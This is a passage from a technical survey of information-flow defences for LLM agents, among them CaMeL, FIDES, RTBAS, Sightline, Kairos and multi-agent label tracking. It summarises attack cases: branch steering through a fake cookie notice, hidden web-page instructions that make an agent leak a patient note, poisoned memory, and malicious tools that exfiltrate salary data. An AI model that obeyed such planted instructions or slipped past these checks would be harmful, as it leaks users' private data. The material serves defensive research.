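In a test on 20 office scenarios that Kravchenko and colleagues wrote themselves, removing child branches from APPA reduced the share of completed tasks from 88% to 56.5% with one model. The scenarios were designed to test recovery from restrictive labels, so child branches may help less in ordinary work.

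### Task B with hidden data

Suppose the private file in Task B is a contract and the owner asks whether the other party has signed it. With variables, the task works as follows:

1. The context label is (T, L). The tool read_file returns the contract, labelled (T, H), and the application stores it as #contract.
2. The planner has the quarantined model check #contract for a signature. The application stores the result as #answer, also labelled (T, H).
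3. The planner asks the application to show #answer to the owner.
4. The planner reads the public file. Its label is (T, L), so its text enters the context.
5. The planner publishes the fix, and permitted flow allows it because the context is still public.

The published FIDES algorithm inserts variables only into tool calls, so step 3 borrows the display function of Willison's controller.

Hiding also protects against the version of Task B where the model copies a private line into the public fix. The planner can't copy the line because it can't see it. If it inserts #contract into the fix by mistake, the argument's label is H and the check fails.

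With a child branch, the outcome depends on what happens to the answer:

| Method | Context label before publication | Task B | Private information the planner has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | (T, H) | Block | The whole contract |
| Hidden variable | (T, L) | Allow | None |
| Branch that messages the owner and returns nothing | (T, L) | Allow | None |
| Branch that returns a private yes or no | (T, H) | Block | One bit |
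| Branch that returns a yes or no an administrator has declared public | (T, L) | Allow | One bit |

The FIDES experiments don't show how well this works for private data, because Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data and relied on policy checks alone for confidentiality. Microsoft's Agent Framework also hides only untrusted results by default, so a developer who wants the result in the table has to extend the framework.

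### What hiding costs

A planner that works with variables makes new kinds of mistakes. Costa and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names, so it finished some tasks late or not at all. The effect is clearest in AgentDojo's travel tasks, where the policy rarely blocked anything and hiding data therefore had little benefit. GPT-4o completed 73% of these tasks with the basic planner but 41% with FIDES, while the stronger o1 model completed 68% with FIDES. Both models are now old, and current ones probably handle variables better.

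Hiding also requires extra model calls. Task B needs one to answer the owner's question, and a follow-up such as "When did they sign?" needs another, because the planner can't see the first answer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on agents that operate a computer's screen and mouse. A CaMeL version processed 1.88 times as much text as an undefended agent, and a FIDES version processed 29.6 times as much. The FIDES version processed so much more because it sent the full history to the planner at every step, while the CaMeL version planned once.

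The most serious drawback is lost flexibility. A person who read in the contract that a later agreement had replaced it would look for that agreement, but the planner receives only the answer to whether this one was signed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in an industrial maintenance test. When one agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a different machine or period, and the program written in advance continued with the wrong data.

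CaMeL also needed a full description of each tool's output format, because its planner writes code to process results it hasn't seen. Even with these descriptions, its task completion rate across five models averaged 21.6 percentage points lower than that of undefended agents. For the two strongest models, the gap was 13.4 points.

APPA's branches also make integration harder. A gateway in front of the tools can check calls, but it cannot open a branch, because opening one requires control over what enters the model's context.

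### Extensions of CaMeL in 2026

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer use, where a planner normally looks at the screen before every click. Their planner instead writes one program in advance, with a branch for each expected situation. At run time, quarantined models check the screen for details such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and their answers determine which branch runs. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. With up to three attempts per task, the agent solved 35 of 60 tasks, compared with 11 for a version without this planning method.

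An attacker can still choose which branch the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent's routine for dismissing such notices clicked on it and opened the attacker's site. Comparing the screen with the page's code, or asking a second model, did not reliably prevent this. CaMeL's usual policies are hard to apply here because a click at a point on the screen has no fixed meaning for a policy to check.

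CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of possible steps and tests rules about their order, for example that a security agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path and can repair the program. The advance check reproduced 22 of the 28 trust policies that CaMeL used on AgentDojo.

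CaMeLoT has the same limitation as a fixed label on read_file, because a document's permitted readers are unknown until the tool opens it. CaMeLoT treats a value as untrusted if its source is uncertain, and leaves the "Readers" checks to CaMeL at run time.

Garby and colleagues found leaks that CaMeL's tracking misses. One example involves a private bank balance and two variables, "tmp" and "rich", that start out true and public:

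1. If the balance is above a threshold, set "tmp" to false.
2. If "tmp" is still true, set "rich" to false.
3. If "rich" is true, send an email.

If the balance is high, the program skips the change to "rich" in step 2, so CaMeL never marks "rich" as private. The email goes out and reveals that the balance is high. An outsider could not easily plant such code, because CaMeL's planner writes its program from the user's request alone. But the example shows that CaMeL's labels do not guarantee secrecy for every program the planner might write.

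The other leak comes from CaMeL retrying after a failure. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the retry loop runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and gave a computer-checked proof that every program in it satisfies a form of non-interference. This means private data cannot change the probability of anything an outsider observes, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Unlike explicit secrecy, this guarantee covers implicit flows such as the one through "rich". Developers can still mark untrusted data as trusted, but only with an explicit command that a reviewer can find in the code.

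## Estimating which inputs shaped an output

The application has to hide the contract before the planner reads it. Once the contract is in the context, conservative tracking gives the label H to everything the model writes, including the public fix in Task B. Permissive propagation instead estimates which inputs influenced an output and keeps only their labels. If the assistant wrote the fix from the public file alone, the fix gets the label L and passes the permitted-flow check.

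The effect of a wrong estimate depends on how the system uses it. The system can remove the inputs that seem irrelevant and have the model write the output again, so that the removed text cannot flow in. If it instead keeps the original output and changes only the label, information leaks from any input that was wrongly judged irrelevant.

### Writing the output again from fewer inputs

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, put a wrapper around a model that answers questions from labelled documents:

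1. The model answers using all the documents.
2. The wrapper looks for a more permissive label. For each candidate, it sets aside every document with a stricter label and measures how likely the model would be to write the same answer from the rest.
3. It chooses an acceptable label, and the model answers again from the reduced set.
4. It returns only the new answer, with the new label.

Step 2 uses perplexity, which is 1 for a text the model is certain of and higher for less likely texts. A candidate label is acceptable if

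perplexity with the reduced set − perplexity with all documents ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance that the developer chooses. Suppose the model gives each token of the answer (roughly a word) a probability of 80% with all the documents and 70% without the private ones. The perplexity rises from 1/0.8 = 1.25 to 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. The increase of 0.18 is within the tolerance of 0.2 that the researchers used for agents.

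The search goes through labels because there are too many possible sets of documents. With two levels, it has only one reduced set to test. If each of 14 documents has its own label, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations, although the search can skip many of them.

Step 2 can produce errors, and an attacker may be able to cause them. But the model cannot copy text it did not receive in step 3, so an error makes the answer worse without disclosing an excluded document. An attacker can still prevent the wrapper from finding a more permissive label by adding distracting untrusted text.

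The researchers tested the search with Llama-2 models of two sizes. On 64 questions about invented people's personal details, each with 14 documents, it found exactly the right labels for 86%. Trusted sources alone were enough for 647 of 3,465 questions about news articles. The search detected this in 57% of those cases with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one.

They also wrote 40 agent conversations in which a search tool returned two documents. In 20 of them, the agent didn't need the untrusted document, and the label search found a better label in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in 9 and 16, respectively. Current models may give better answers to that question, but the answer provides no protection unless the system also regenerates the output.

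### Screening the history before each tool call

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, apply the idea to tool calls. Their system divides the agent's history into labelled regions, such as messages or parts of messages:

1. A screener selects the regions that matter for the next step.
2. The system joins their labels into one label for the step.
3. It blanks out every region whose label is not at or below that label.
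4. The model chooses a tool call from what remains.
5. If the tool's policy does not accept the step's label, the system asks the user. The tool's result inherits the step's label, joined with its own.

One version of the screener is a second language model that receives the history with numbered regions and names the relevant ones. The other version uses attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. The agent drafts a message, and a small open model computes the attention between the draft and each region. A neural network trained on 40 labelled test cases then classifies each region as relevant or not, with 81% accuracy on test data.

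Zhong and colleagues estimate that the label search by Siddiqui and colleagues would need 16 to 64 extra model calls for a lattice with four to six levels, whereas their own judge needs one. The estimate is a worst case, because a search through strictly ordered levels needs at most one test per level.

With GPT-4o as the agent, RTBAS stopped every policy-violating attack in 629 AgentDojo test cases. Under attack, the share of tasks completed fell by less than 1% with the judge and by 3% with attention. Without attacks, it fell by 10% with the judge and 7.4% with attention. Every call that would have needed approval was refused in the experiment, so an agent should complete more tasks when a user is present to approve calls.

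Results were much worse on the Slack tasks, where the agent completed 22% with the judge and 33% with attention. Many of these tasks require the agent to act on what it reads on untrusted websites, and even a perfect screener can't remove a label from text that the task depends on.

The researchers also wrote 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks with private data and no attacker. A system that asked the user before every call asked needlessly in 11 of them. The judge asked needlessly in 3 and failed to ask when it should have in 4. The attention screener asked needlessly in 6 and failed to ask in 4. (The definitions of these two errors in the paper's text must be swapped, because a system that always asks can't fail to ask.) When the system fails to ask, it has blanked out the private data, so the agent might try to book a flight without a card number but does not disclose the number.

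Screening roughly doubles both the running time and the cost. A banking task took 9.7 seconds and cost 3.2 cents with the judge, compared with 4.4 seconds and 1.5 cents without protection.

### What the choice of inputs reveals

Both groups argue that a wrong selection cannot compromise security, because the final output depends only on the inputs that remain. The output is generated without the excluded text, but the system read that text to decide what to exclude, so the selection itself can reveal something about it.

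Suppose a public plan gives a product's launch date as May, and the owner asks the assistant to announce the date. A private memo is also in the context. If the memo also gives May, so does the draft, and the label search allows publication because the public plan alone supports that date. If the memo gives September, the draft does too, but it keeps the label H because the public plan doesn't support September, and the policy blocks it. Anyone who was expecting the announcement can then infer from its absence that the launch has been delayed.

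The limit on typed outputs also applies here. A choice between public and private reveals at most one bit per output, but up to 14 bits if 14 documents have separate labels. Planted instructions could try to make each of several selections depend on a different part of a secret.

The system can avoid this leak by fixing the label in advance. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that when the required label is already known, the system can skip the search and supply only documents at or below that label. In the example, the assistant would always write the announcement without the memo, so the selection would reveal nothing. However, the announced date might be wrong.

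### Why comparing texts is not enough

A system that keeps the original output has to work out afterwards where that output's content came from. The simplest method looks for strings that the output shares with each input. This catches a copied password or email address but misses many of the other ways a language model uses its inputs.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page whose hidden instructions tell a research agent to rewrite a confidential patient note in polished language and include it in its report. The report discloses the patient's cancer and treatment without quoting the note. Summaries cause a similar problem, because one new sentence may condense ten pages.

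Text matching can miss an input that influenced a decision, because the output may not repeat any of the input's text. If an email leads the agent to call a particular tool whenever a message is urgent, the call may not contain any words from the email. The rebuild_site call that revealed a signed contract was one example. Text matching also raises false alarms when two texts share a topic or when a fact in the output came from the model's training data.

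### Sightline's calibrated estimates

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, estimate influence from the model's attention instead. An input counts as flowing to the output if the output visibly reflects its content, or if the content determined a decision, a computed value or the output's format. This definition covers paraphrases and choices. Sightline works in four steps:

1. It runs the model once over the prompt and the output that the model actually produced.
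2. For each of the model's attention heads, which read the text in different ways, it records how much the output draws on each input.
3. A classifier trained on labelled examples turns these measurements into a score for each input.
4. Sightline drops the labels of inputs that score below a threshold and keeps the rest.

The classifier is necessary because a model can attend strongly to an input without using it. The researchers also prove that weak attention cannot rule out influence. They therefore set the threshold statistically, to miss at most a chosen share α of true flows on average. They take one true flow from each of *n* groups of labelled calls, sort the flows by score and set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, where

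*k* = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋.

With 999 groups and α = 1%, *k* is 10, so at most nine of the calibration flows score below the threshold. The guarantee requires new calls to come from the same distribution as the calibration calls. An attacker who writes text to get a low score would break that assumption.

Other methods remove an input and check whether the output becomes less likely. These fail when two inputs contain the same content. If a salary is in two private files, removing either one changes nothing because the other still supplies it, so testing one file at a time would wrongly indicate that neither influenced the output. The label search by Siddiqui and colleagues avoids this mistake by removing all the private files together.

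The main test used prompts from 2,103 groups of related open-source repositories that the classifier had not seen, and a language model filled in realistic values. Four open models, including Qwen3-8B, each answered the prompts, giving 4,918 input-output pairs per model. Three commercial models judged which inputs had influenced each output. With α = 1%, Sightline removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the unnecessary labels, 1.6 to 2.6 times as many as the best alternative for each model. However, only 12% to 14% of the inputs had not influenced the output, so conservative propagation labeled the rest correctly.

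Sightline took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, fast enough to run before a tool call. A closed model's attention is not available, but an open model can process the same prompt and output instead. When Qwen3-8B did this for the other three models, it scored 14.3 to 15.5 points higher than text matching on a 100-point scale that weighs flows and non-flows equally.

Xu and colleagues also tested a Qwen3-8B agent under attack in AgentDojo, using 120 turns from 106 runs and α = 5%. Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep (labels that conservative propagation had added from inputs that had no influence). Its miss rate per episode was 3.9%. The next-best method removed 38.3%, and the other six removed at most 15.7%.

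An integrity policy using Sightline's labels stopped all 34 tool calls that would have carried out an attack, though a sample this small is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 8%. The attacks came from a general benchmark, so the result doesn't show how Sightline would perform against an attacker who knew how it scored inputs.

### Task B with each method

In Task B, the contract and the assistant's answer about it are in the context when the owner asks for the public fix. Both have the label H, so the system must remove both to regenerate the fix safely. The model then writes the fix from the request and the public file, and permitted flow allows the assistant to publish it. With Sightline, the assistant instead keeps its first draft. If the contract and the answer both score below the threshold, the draft gets the label L and the assistant publishes it.

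Both methods therefore solve Task B when the estimate is right. They differ in what happens when the draft does contain something from the contract and the system fails to notice:

| Method | Estimate is right | System overlooks a private input the draft used | System wrongly keeps a private label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerate from fewer inputs | Publishes a new fix | The new fix lacks the private content and may be worse | Blocks a harmless fix |
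| Keep the draft and change its label | Publishes the draft | Publishes the private content | Blocks a harmless fix |

Suppose the assistant drafts 1,000 public texts a year, each with one private input in the context, and 50 of the drafts contain something from that input. Conservative propagation would block all 1,000. If Sightline's results with the Qwen3-8B agent carried over, Sightline would release about 475 of the 950 harmless drafts and about two of the 50 that disclose private content. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the private files contain.

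The benefit shrinks when the context holds several private inputs, because Sightline must remove every private label before the policy allows publication. If it removed each unnecessary label half the time, independently of the others, a draft with three unused private inputs could be published only one time in eight.

Since write_public_file always requires the label L, the assistant could leave all private material out of the model's context whenever it prepares a public text. This would allow every harmless fix and prevent copying from the private files. It would also limit the damage in Task C, because the outsider's instructions might still make the assistant publish nonsense, but the model wouldn't have the private file when it wrote the text. The decision to start a public text could still depend on private data, unless the model makes that decision from the reduced context too.

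### Auditing finished runs with NeuroTaint

NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, looks for flows in the log of a finished run. It adds a unique marker to each tool result as it arrives, and later examines every call to a sink:

1. It checks whether a marker from an earlier source appears in the call.
2. It looks for long stretches of shared text.
3. It compares the meaning of the call with the meaning of the whole source and of its separate parts.
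4. If it finds nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if neutral text had replaced the source.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they had written for 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contained a flow from source to sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows, a recall of 93.5%, and raised 16 false alarms, for a precision of 92.1%. It found all 75 flows that left a marker, shared text, or a matching fragment, 75 of the 85 recognisable only by meaning, and 37 of the 40 in which the source influenced only a decision.

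The comparison system, based on FIDES, found 108 flows, missed 92, and raised 106 false alarms. The false alarms illustrate label creep, since the system treated a path from source to sink as strong evidence of a flow. The misses are less informative because 40 of them came from four frameworks in which the system flagged nothing. This suggests a problem with the test setup, since conservative propagation should mark everything the model writes after an untrusted read.

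An audit examines the log after the agent has sent the email or published the file, so it can't block either action. An organisation can use the findings to decide which passwords to change, whom to notify and which rules to tighten. Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than speed to using the same checks to block leaks before each call. The audit took an average of 0.25 seconds per run, but the checks would have let through 6.5% of the flows in this test and stopped 8% of the harmless scenarios.

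### Labels that state an amount

All these methods give a yes-or-no answer for each input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes graded labels, which would record how much information an output carries about each source. A draft might be labelled "contract: 1 bit, payroll: 0 bits", and a policy could allow small amounts. The paper suggests measuring influence by removing or changing inputs and observing how the agent's actions change, or by studying the model's internal workings. It presents these ideas as research directions.

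*GIF* (2026) presents a way to calculate such a number using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero only when the two are independent. Xu and colleagues describe GIF as a method that applies small random changes to the model's internal representation of an input and calculates an upper limit on how much information about those changes reaches the next token.

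This measure can be misleadingly low when the model is confident. If a contract is clearly signed, small changes to its representation hardly affect the answer "yes", so the measured flow is close to zero even though the answer reveals that the contract is signed. On the fifth of outputs where the model was most confident, GIF scored 19 to 34 points lower than Sightline at telling true flows from the rest, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance.

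*L3M* avoids estimating influence inside the model. It counts the information when private data crosses into the agent's state, using the length of the encoded message as an upper limit:

information about the secret ≤ length of the message in bits.

The agent's later output cannot reveal more about the secret than the agent took in. This limit is reliable but strict, because reading a 10,000-byte contract would use 80,000 bits of the allowance. The agent uses less of the allowance if a quarantined reader reads the contract and returns only a choice from a short menu.

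A small number of bits can disclose something important. Suppose a private file records whether a company is about to merge, and outsiders think there is a 1% chance of a merger. The answer carries about 0.08 bits on average, because it is nearly always the expected "no". A policy that allowed leaks of up to 0.1 bits would let the agent publish the answer even when the merger was going ahead.

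## Keeping labels across memory, tools and several agents

The checks described so far follow data through a single session. Many agents also save notes for later, call tools that keep state between calls, and pass work to other agents. At each of these points, text can lose its label, and the next check treats it as new data.

### A private date saved on Monday

Suppose the repository assistant gets two more tools, save_note and read_notes, which keep short notes between sessions. A private contract moves a product launch to September.

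1. On Monday, the owner asks about the contract. The assistant reads it, and the context label becomes (T, H).
2. The assistant saves the note "launch moved to September". The session ends, and the application discards the context label.
3. On Tuesday, a new session starts at (T, L). The owner asks the assistant to update the public project page.
4. The assistant reads its notes. They have no labels, and the application treats unlabelled data as trusted and public, so the context stays at (T, L).
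5. The assistant publishes the September date, and permitted flow allows it.

Nobody attacked the assistant, and Tuesday's check gave the right answer for the label it had. In a similar case from Cai and colleagues' benchmark, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on day 1 and writes it into a report on day 4. The comparison system based on FIDES missed it. *MemLineage* (2026) explains that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run.

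The remedy is to save the label with the note and join it to the context label whenever an agent reads the note. Tuesday's context then becomes (T, H), and the publication fails. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) proves that a rule of this kind stops a related attack, in which an outsider's email plants an instruction in memory that the agent follows in a later session. Under that rule, each memory entry gets a permanent label, reading a tainted entry taints the session, and a tainted session cannot use a sink. The rule is also severe, because reading the inbox taints the session and an email assistant could then not send anything.

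### The right label for a note

The cautious choice is to give each note the label the context has when the note is saved. Every note saved on Monday would then be private, even one recording that the owner prefers British spelling. Reading that note on Tuesday would stop the assistant from publishing, so label creep would outlast the session that caused it.

*AgentKernel* (2026) describes an operating system for agents. It calls this approach sound but unusable, and instead labels each memory item according to the parts of the session that support it. The spelling note would stay public. However, an attacker could write text that obscures where an item came from, which might give the item too permissive a label, so AgentKernel keeps separate limits on what the agent's process may do.

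Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how much information about sources is kept when a model writes the memories. They built 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a fact, such as living in Seattle. In the other, the same fact comes only from a tool, a document or the assistant's own suggestion. In a later task, the agent must act on the fact in the first case and must not in the second. This tests a form of integrity, because what the agent may do depends on the fact's source.

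The researchers tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions on each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories implied more authority than their source had. The remaining combination saved none of the facts from unauthorised sources. On average, the models overstated the authority of 17.8% of these facts, left out 74.0% and kept 8.2% with their limits intact.

The researchers then gave each model a prepared memory and the later task:

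| Memory given to the model | Forbidden actions taken | Permitted actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| The fact alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The fact with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The fact alone with a correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The fact alone with the strictest label from the whole conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Without a label, the models acted on both kinds of memory about equally often. The strictest label prevented most forbidden actions but also nearly all the useful ones. Even correct labels worked only when the model followed them. GPT-5.4 mini took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases when the bare fact had a correct label.

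In a complete pipeline, a model picked the message that best supported each memory, and code converted the sender's role into a label. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while completed tasks went from 139 to 140. The automatic labels were too permissive for about 27 of 4,453 memories (0.6%). This error rate is low for ordinary use, but an attacker may need only one such memory.

A stored label also needs protection from later edits. In *PerMIT* (2026), memory blocks never change once written. If someone confirms an untrusted block after seeing its text, the system creates a trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted.

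### Summaries within a long session

Labels can also disappear within a session. When a conversation nears the model's length limit, many applications replace the older part with a model-written summary, a step called compaction. The summary's label should be the join of the labels of everything it replaces. If the application instead treats the summary as a new message from the user, the label changes from (U, H) to (T, L).

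*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) demonstrates such a failure in Progent, a defence that uses a language model to derive tool permissions from the user's request. After compaction, Progent derives them from the summary, which may contain an attacker's text, so it can allow a recipient that it had previously blocked. When a small model wrote the summaries, attacks that Progent had blocked before compaction succeeded afterwards about as often as they did against an undefended agent.

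Summaries lose the user's constraints as well. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the compaction methods in one benchmark kept an average of 17% of these constraints, while extracting them separately and pinning them in the context preserved most of them. In a coding benchmark, replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising them and cost less. Placeholders also suit tracked labels, because the application can store the original result with its label and fetch both if the agent needs the result again.

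### SPA checks the plan before running it

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, keep labels on stored values and keep the values away from the planner. For each request, their system works as follows:

1. The planner receives the request, the list of tools and short descriptions of stored results. It sees neither the results themselves nor their labels.
2. It writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored value, call a tool, ask a quarantined model, show something to the user, branch, or loop.
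3. A checker goes through the plan, works out the label of every value and rejects the plan if any tool call would break a rule.
4. If the plan passes, an interpreter runs it exactly as written.
5. The system stores each new result with its label and a description for later planners.

On Tuesday, the planner might see the description "launch date from the contract" and write a plan that retrieves the date and publishes it. The checker restores the label H from Monday and rejects the plan before any tool runs. SPA does not send the reason back to the planner, because repeated attempts could let an attacker influence the plan, so the owner has to make a new request.

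The checker must label results that do not exist yet. For this it uses a fixed output label for each tool:

label of the inputs = branch label ⊔ labels of the values used

result label = label of the inputs ⊔ fixed output label of the tool

SPA tracks labels through the plan but starts from fixed ones. If a single tool, read_file, read both public and private files, its output would need the label H, and the checker would reject Task A. With separate tools for each, SPA allows Task A. It also allows Task B, because showing the owner a private answer doesn't change the label of a public file.

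The branch label, which programming-language researchers call the program-counter label, records what determined whether a step would run. If the plan calls rebuild_site only when a private contract is signed, the condition depends on a value labelled H, so every step inside the branch, even a call without arguments, gets at least the label H. If rebuild_site accepts only L, the checker rejects the plan and prevents a leak that explicit secrecy allows. The same rule applies to loops, because the number of repetitions can reveal how many items a private list contains. Some information could still escape through failures, because the interpreter abandons the rest of the plan when a tool fails.

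To test reuse across requests, Girrens and Wang split the 97 AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five turns. GPT-5.4-nano wrote the plans.

| Measure | Without label checks | With label checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Later turns that retrieved an available stored result | 95.4% | 89.9% |

The label checks reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half, mainly because many tasks pass outside data to tools that require trusted inputs. They could improve security only slightly, since planning before running any tools had already stopped nearly all the attacks. Two of the attacks counted as successful against the version with label checks were in runs where the checker had rejected the plan.

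The attack was also a weak test of memory because, as Girrens and Wang note, it mainly targets fresh tool results. Even when they showed stored values to the planner and turned off the label checks, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. The experiment therefore provides clearer evidence of the labels' drawbacks than of their protection against attacks.

### Kairos labels data at the system boundary

SPA requires control over the planner, which a company using a closed commercial agent doesn't have. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole agent in a virtual machine and places a monitor outside it. The monitor detects file operations and network requests, whether they come from a tool call, a shell command or a script the agent wrote.

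The operator declares which sources are trusted, which data is sensitive and which destinations may receive it. The monitor cannot see how the model turns its inputs into outputs, so it has to assign labels again as data leaves. For a network request, it checks whether the destination matches a value from a trusted source and whether the content contains any word or other token from a sensitive source. If the destination doesn't match or the content contains such a token, Kairos holds the request and usually lets the agent continue while a person or a separate language model decides whether to release it.

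Kairos has a more cautious rule for files. A location the agent writes to inherits the merged labels of everything the agent has read before. If the agent reads the contract and then writes notes.txt, the notes still count as sensitive on Tuesday, even if they only paraphrase the contract. A shopping list the agent writes after reading the contract would also count as sensitive.

The rule for requests is looser, so a paraphrase can still get out at the last step. If Tuesday's notes say "September" and the agent publishes "early autumn", the monitor finds no match. Data also loses its sensitivity label if the agent moves it before reading it, for example by renaming a private file whose label depends on its path. Hempel and colleagues considered applying the labels of everything the agent has read to every later request. This would close both gaps but hold up nearly every request after the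 first untrusted read.

With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. When the researchers made the monitor refuse every action it would otherwise have held for review, task completion fell to 42.7% and attack success hardly changed. About half of the completed tasks therefore depended on the language model that reviews held actions. These tests used simulated tool calls, and AgentDojo resets the agent after each task, so they provide little evidence of how well file labels work from one session to the next.

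### Tools that remember earlier calls

A tool can lose a label even when the agent saves nothing. Local MCP servers usually run as one long-lived process, so the same program receives the data from every call. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts text from scanned documents. The tool receives a salary sheet in one call. In a later call, it receives an invoice to send to an outside text-recognition service, which is allowed to see financial data but not salaries. Hidden code in the tool adds the salary sheet to the request.

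The label check passes because the later call contains only the invoice, and the application cannot check what the tool has stored. Aun and colleagues use the term "invocation purity" for the missing assumption that what a call sends to a destination depends only on data the destination is allowed to receive. A non-malicious tool can also violate this assumption, for example if its cache returns part of an earlier document.

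They also tested CaMeL's own code with a tool that received a private email in one call and returned its text in a second. CaMeL blocked the agent from sending the original email to an untrusted recipient, but it labelled the second reply public and allowed the agent to send that. The leak was possible only because the configuration listed the tool as free of side effects. CaMeL trusts such declarations without checking them, much as other schemes trust a fixed label.

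To solve this, the researchers control what data each running copy of a tool can access. For every call, their system starts fresh copies from a process that has never held user data. If a call includes both the invoice and the salary sheet, one copy receives only the invoice and may contact the outside service. Another receives both and returns its answer to the agent, but its requests to the service never leave the machine. If the tool needs to keep data, the system stores it outside the copies, with a label.

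| Protection | Runs with a leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Labels on each call's result | 108 |
| Labels, plus limits on files and destinations | 51 |
| The same, with a new process for each call | 15 |
| Separate clean copies for each level of access | 0 |

The researchers wrote the malicious tools themselves, and many of the 108 leaks did not involve memory. Some tools stole files or sent data directly to an attacker, which a label on the result cannot prevent. Starting a new process for each call removes remembered data, but a tool can still mix two documents that it receives in the same call.

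A scheme that assumes honest tools limits what the agent does with data, but not what a tool does with data it has received. An organisation can run local tools in separate copies, which adds 10 to 49 milliseconds to calls that need only one copy. It can't copy a remote service, so Aun and colleagues label each reply from one as if it contained everything the service is allowed to receive. This label is fixed, and it brings back needless blocking. In one test, it stopped three public posts by an honest remote tool, while labels based on each call stopped one.

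### Handing work to another agent

An agent usually delegates work to another agent by writing a message, which the second agent treats as its user's request. User messages have the label (T, L), trusted and public, by default, so a private, untrusted paragraph in that message can acquire the same label.

Peters-Gill and colleagues built an attack that exploits this weakness, using three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A second agent fetches the records from a database where an attacker has planted an instruction. The coordinator hides the records from its planner but puts the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent's planner reads the planted instruction as part of its task and emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

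The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into two parts. The second planner reads the instruction, which must not depend on any tool result. Data from tools travels separately as hidden variables that keep the record of their sources and permitted readers. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that still succeeded with CaMeL on each agent had crossed between agents in this way.

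On an industrial maintenance benchmark, the extension lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, but by only 0.85 points for the two strongest models. The tests used no rules about confidential data, so they don't show how much more work such rules would block. They also cover only agents that call one another as tools. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a broader approach, SafeFlow, which passes risk labels along a graph of tasks, messages, tool events and agents. A model assigns those labels, so they can be wrong before they are passed on.

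### How the layout of agents affects label creep

If labels survive every handover, they can spread through the whole group of agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this spread in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, without running a language model. Most of their experiments used 1,000 randomly generated tasks, each with 20 tool calls. They tested layouts such as a ring, a star with a central coordinator, and a mesh in which every agent can contact every other.

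The simulation combines fixed and tracked labels. Each tool call has a fixed label, low or high, and calling a high one raises the agent's label. From then on the label is tracked. It passes to any agent that receives or forwards the first agent's context, and it never falls. The researchers measure the damage as

utility loss = high-sensitivity tool calls / all tool calls.

A call counts as high-sensitivity if it introduces sensitive data or if the agent making it already has a high label. The number of such calls measures how far labels spread, not how many calls a policy would block.

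Across nine layouts, networks with a higher density, the share of possible direct links that exist, tended to lose less utility (rank correlation −0.96). In a sparse network, messages pass through other agents, which pick up the label on the way. With five working agents and four sensitive calls per task, the star lost about five percentage points more utility than an ideal layout, and the ring about three. The mesh matched the ideal, but it needs n(n − 1)/2 links for n agents, or 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty, and someone has to monitor all of them.

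Grouping the sensitive tools in a few agents reduced the loss in every layout. With 10 sensitive calls out of 20, an agent that gets four calls at random has about a 4% chance of getting no sensitive calls. Grouping leaves some agents with none, and they stay at the low level until sensitive context reaches them. The benefit was greatest in well-connected layouts, because in less connected layouts messages still carried the labels through agents that did not need them.

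Some loss remained even in the ideal layout, which directly links exactly those agents that need each other's results. Part of it comes from how loss is measured. If 10 of the 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 50% even if no label spreads. The rest arises because an agent's label never falls. Once an agent has made a sensitive call or received sensitive context, all its later calls count as high-sensitivity, even those that don't need the sensitive data. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification.

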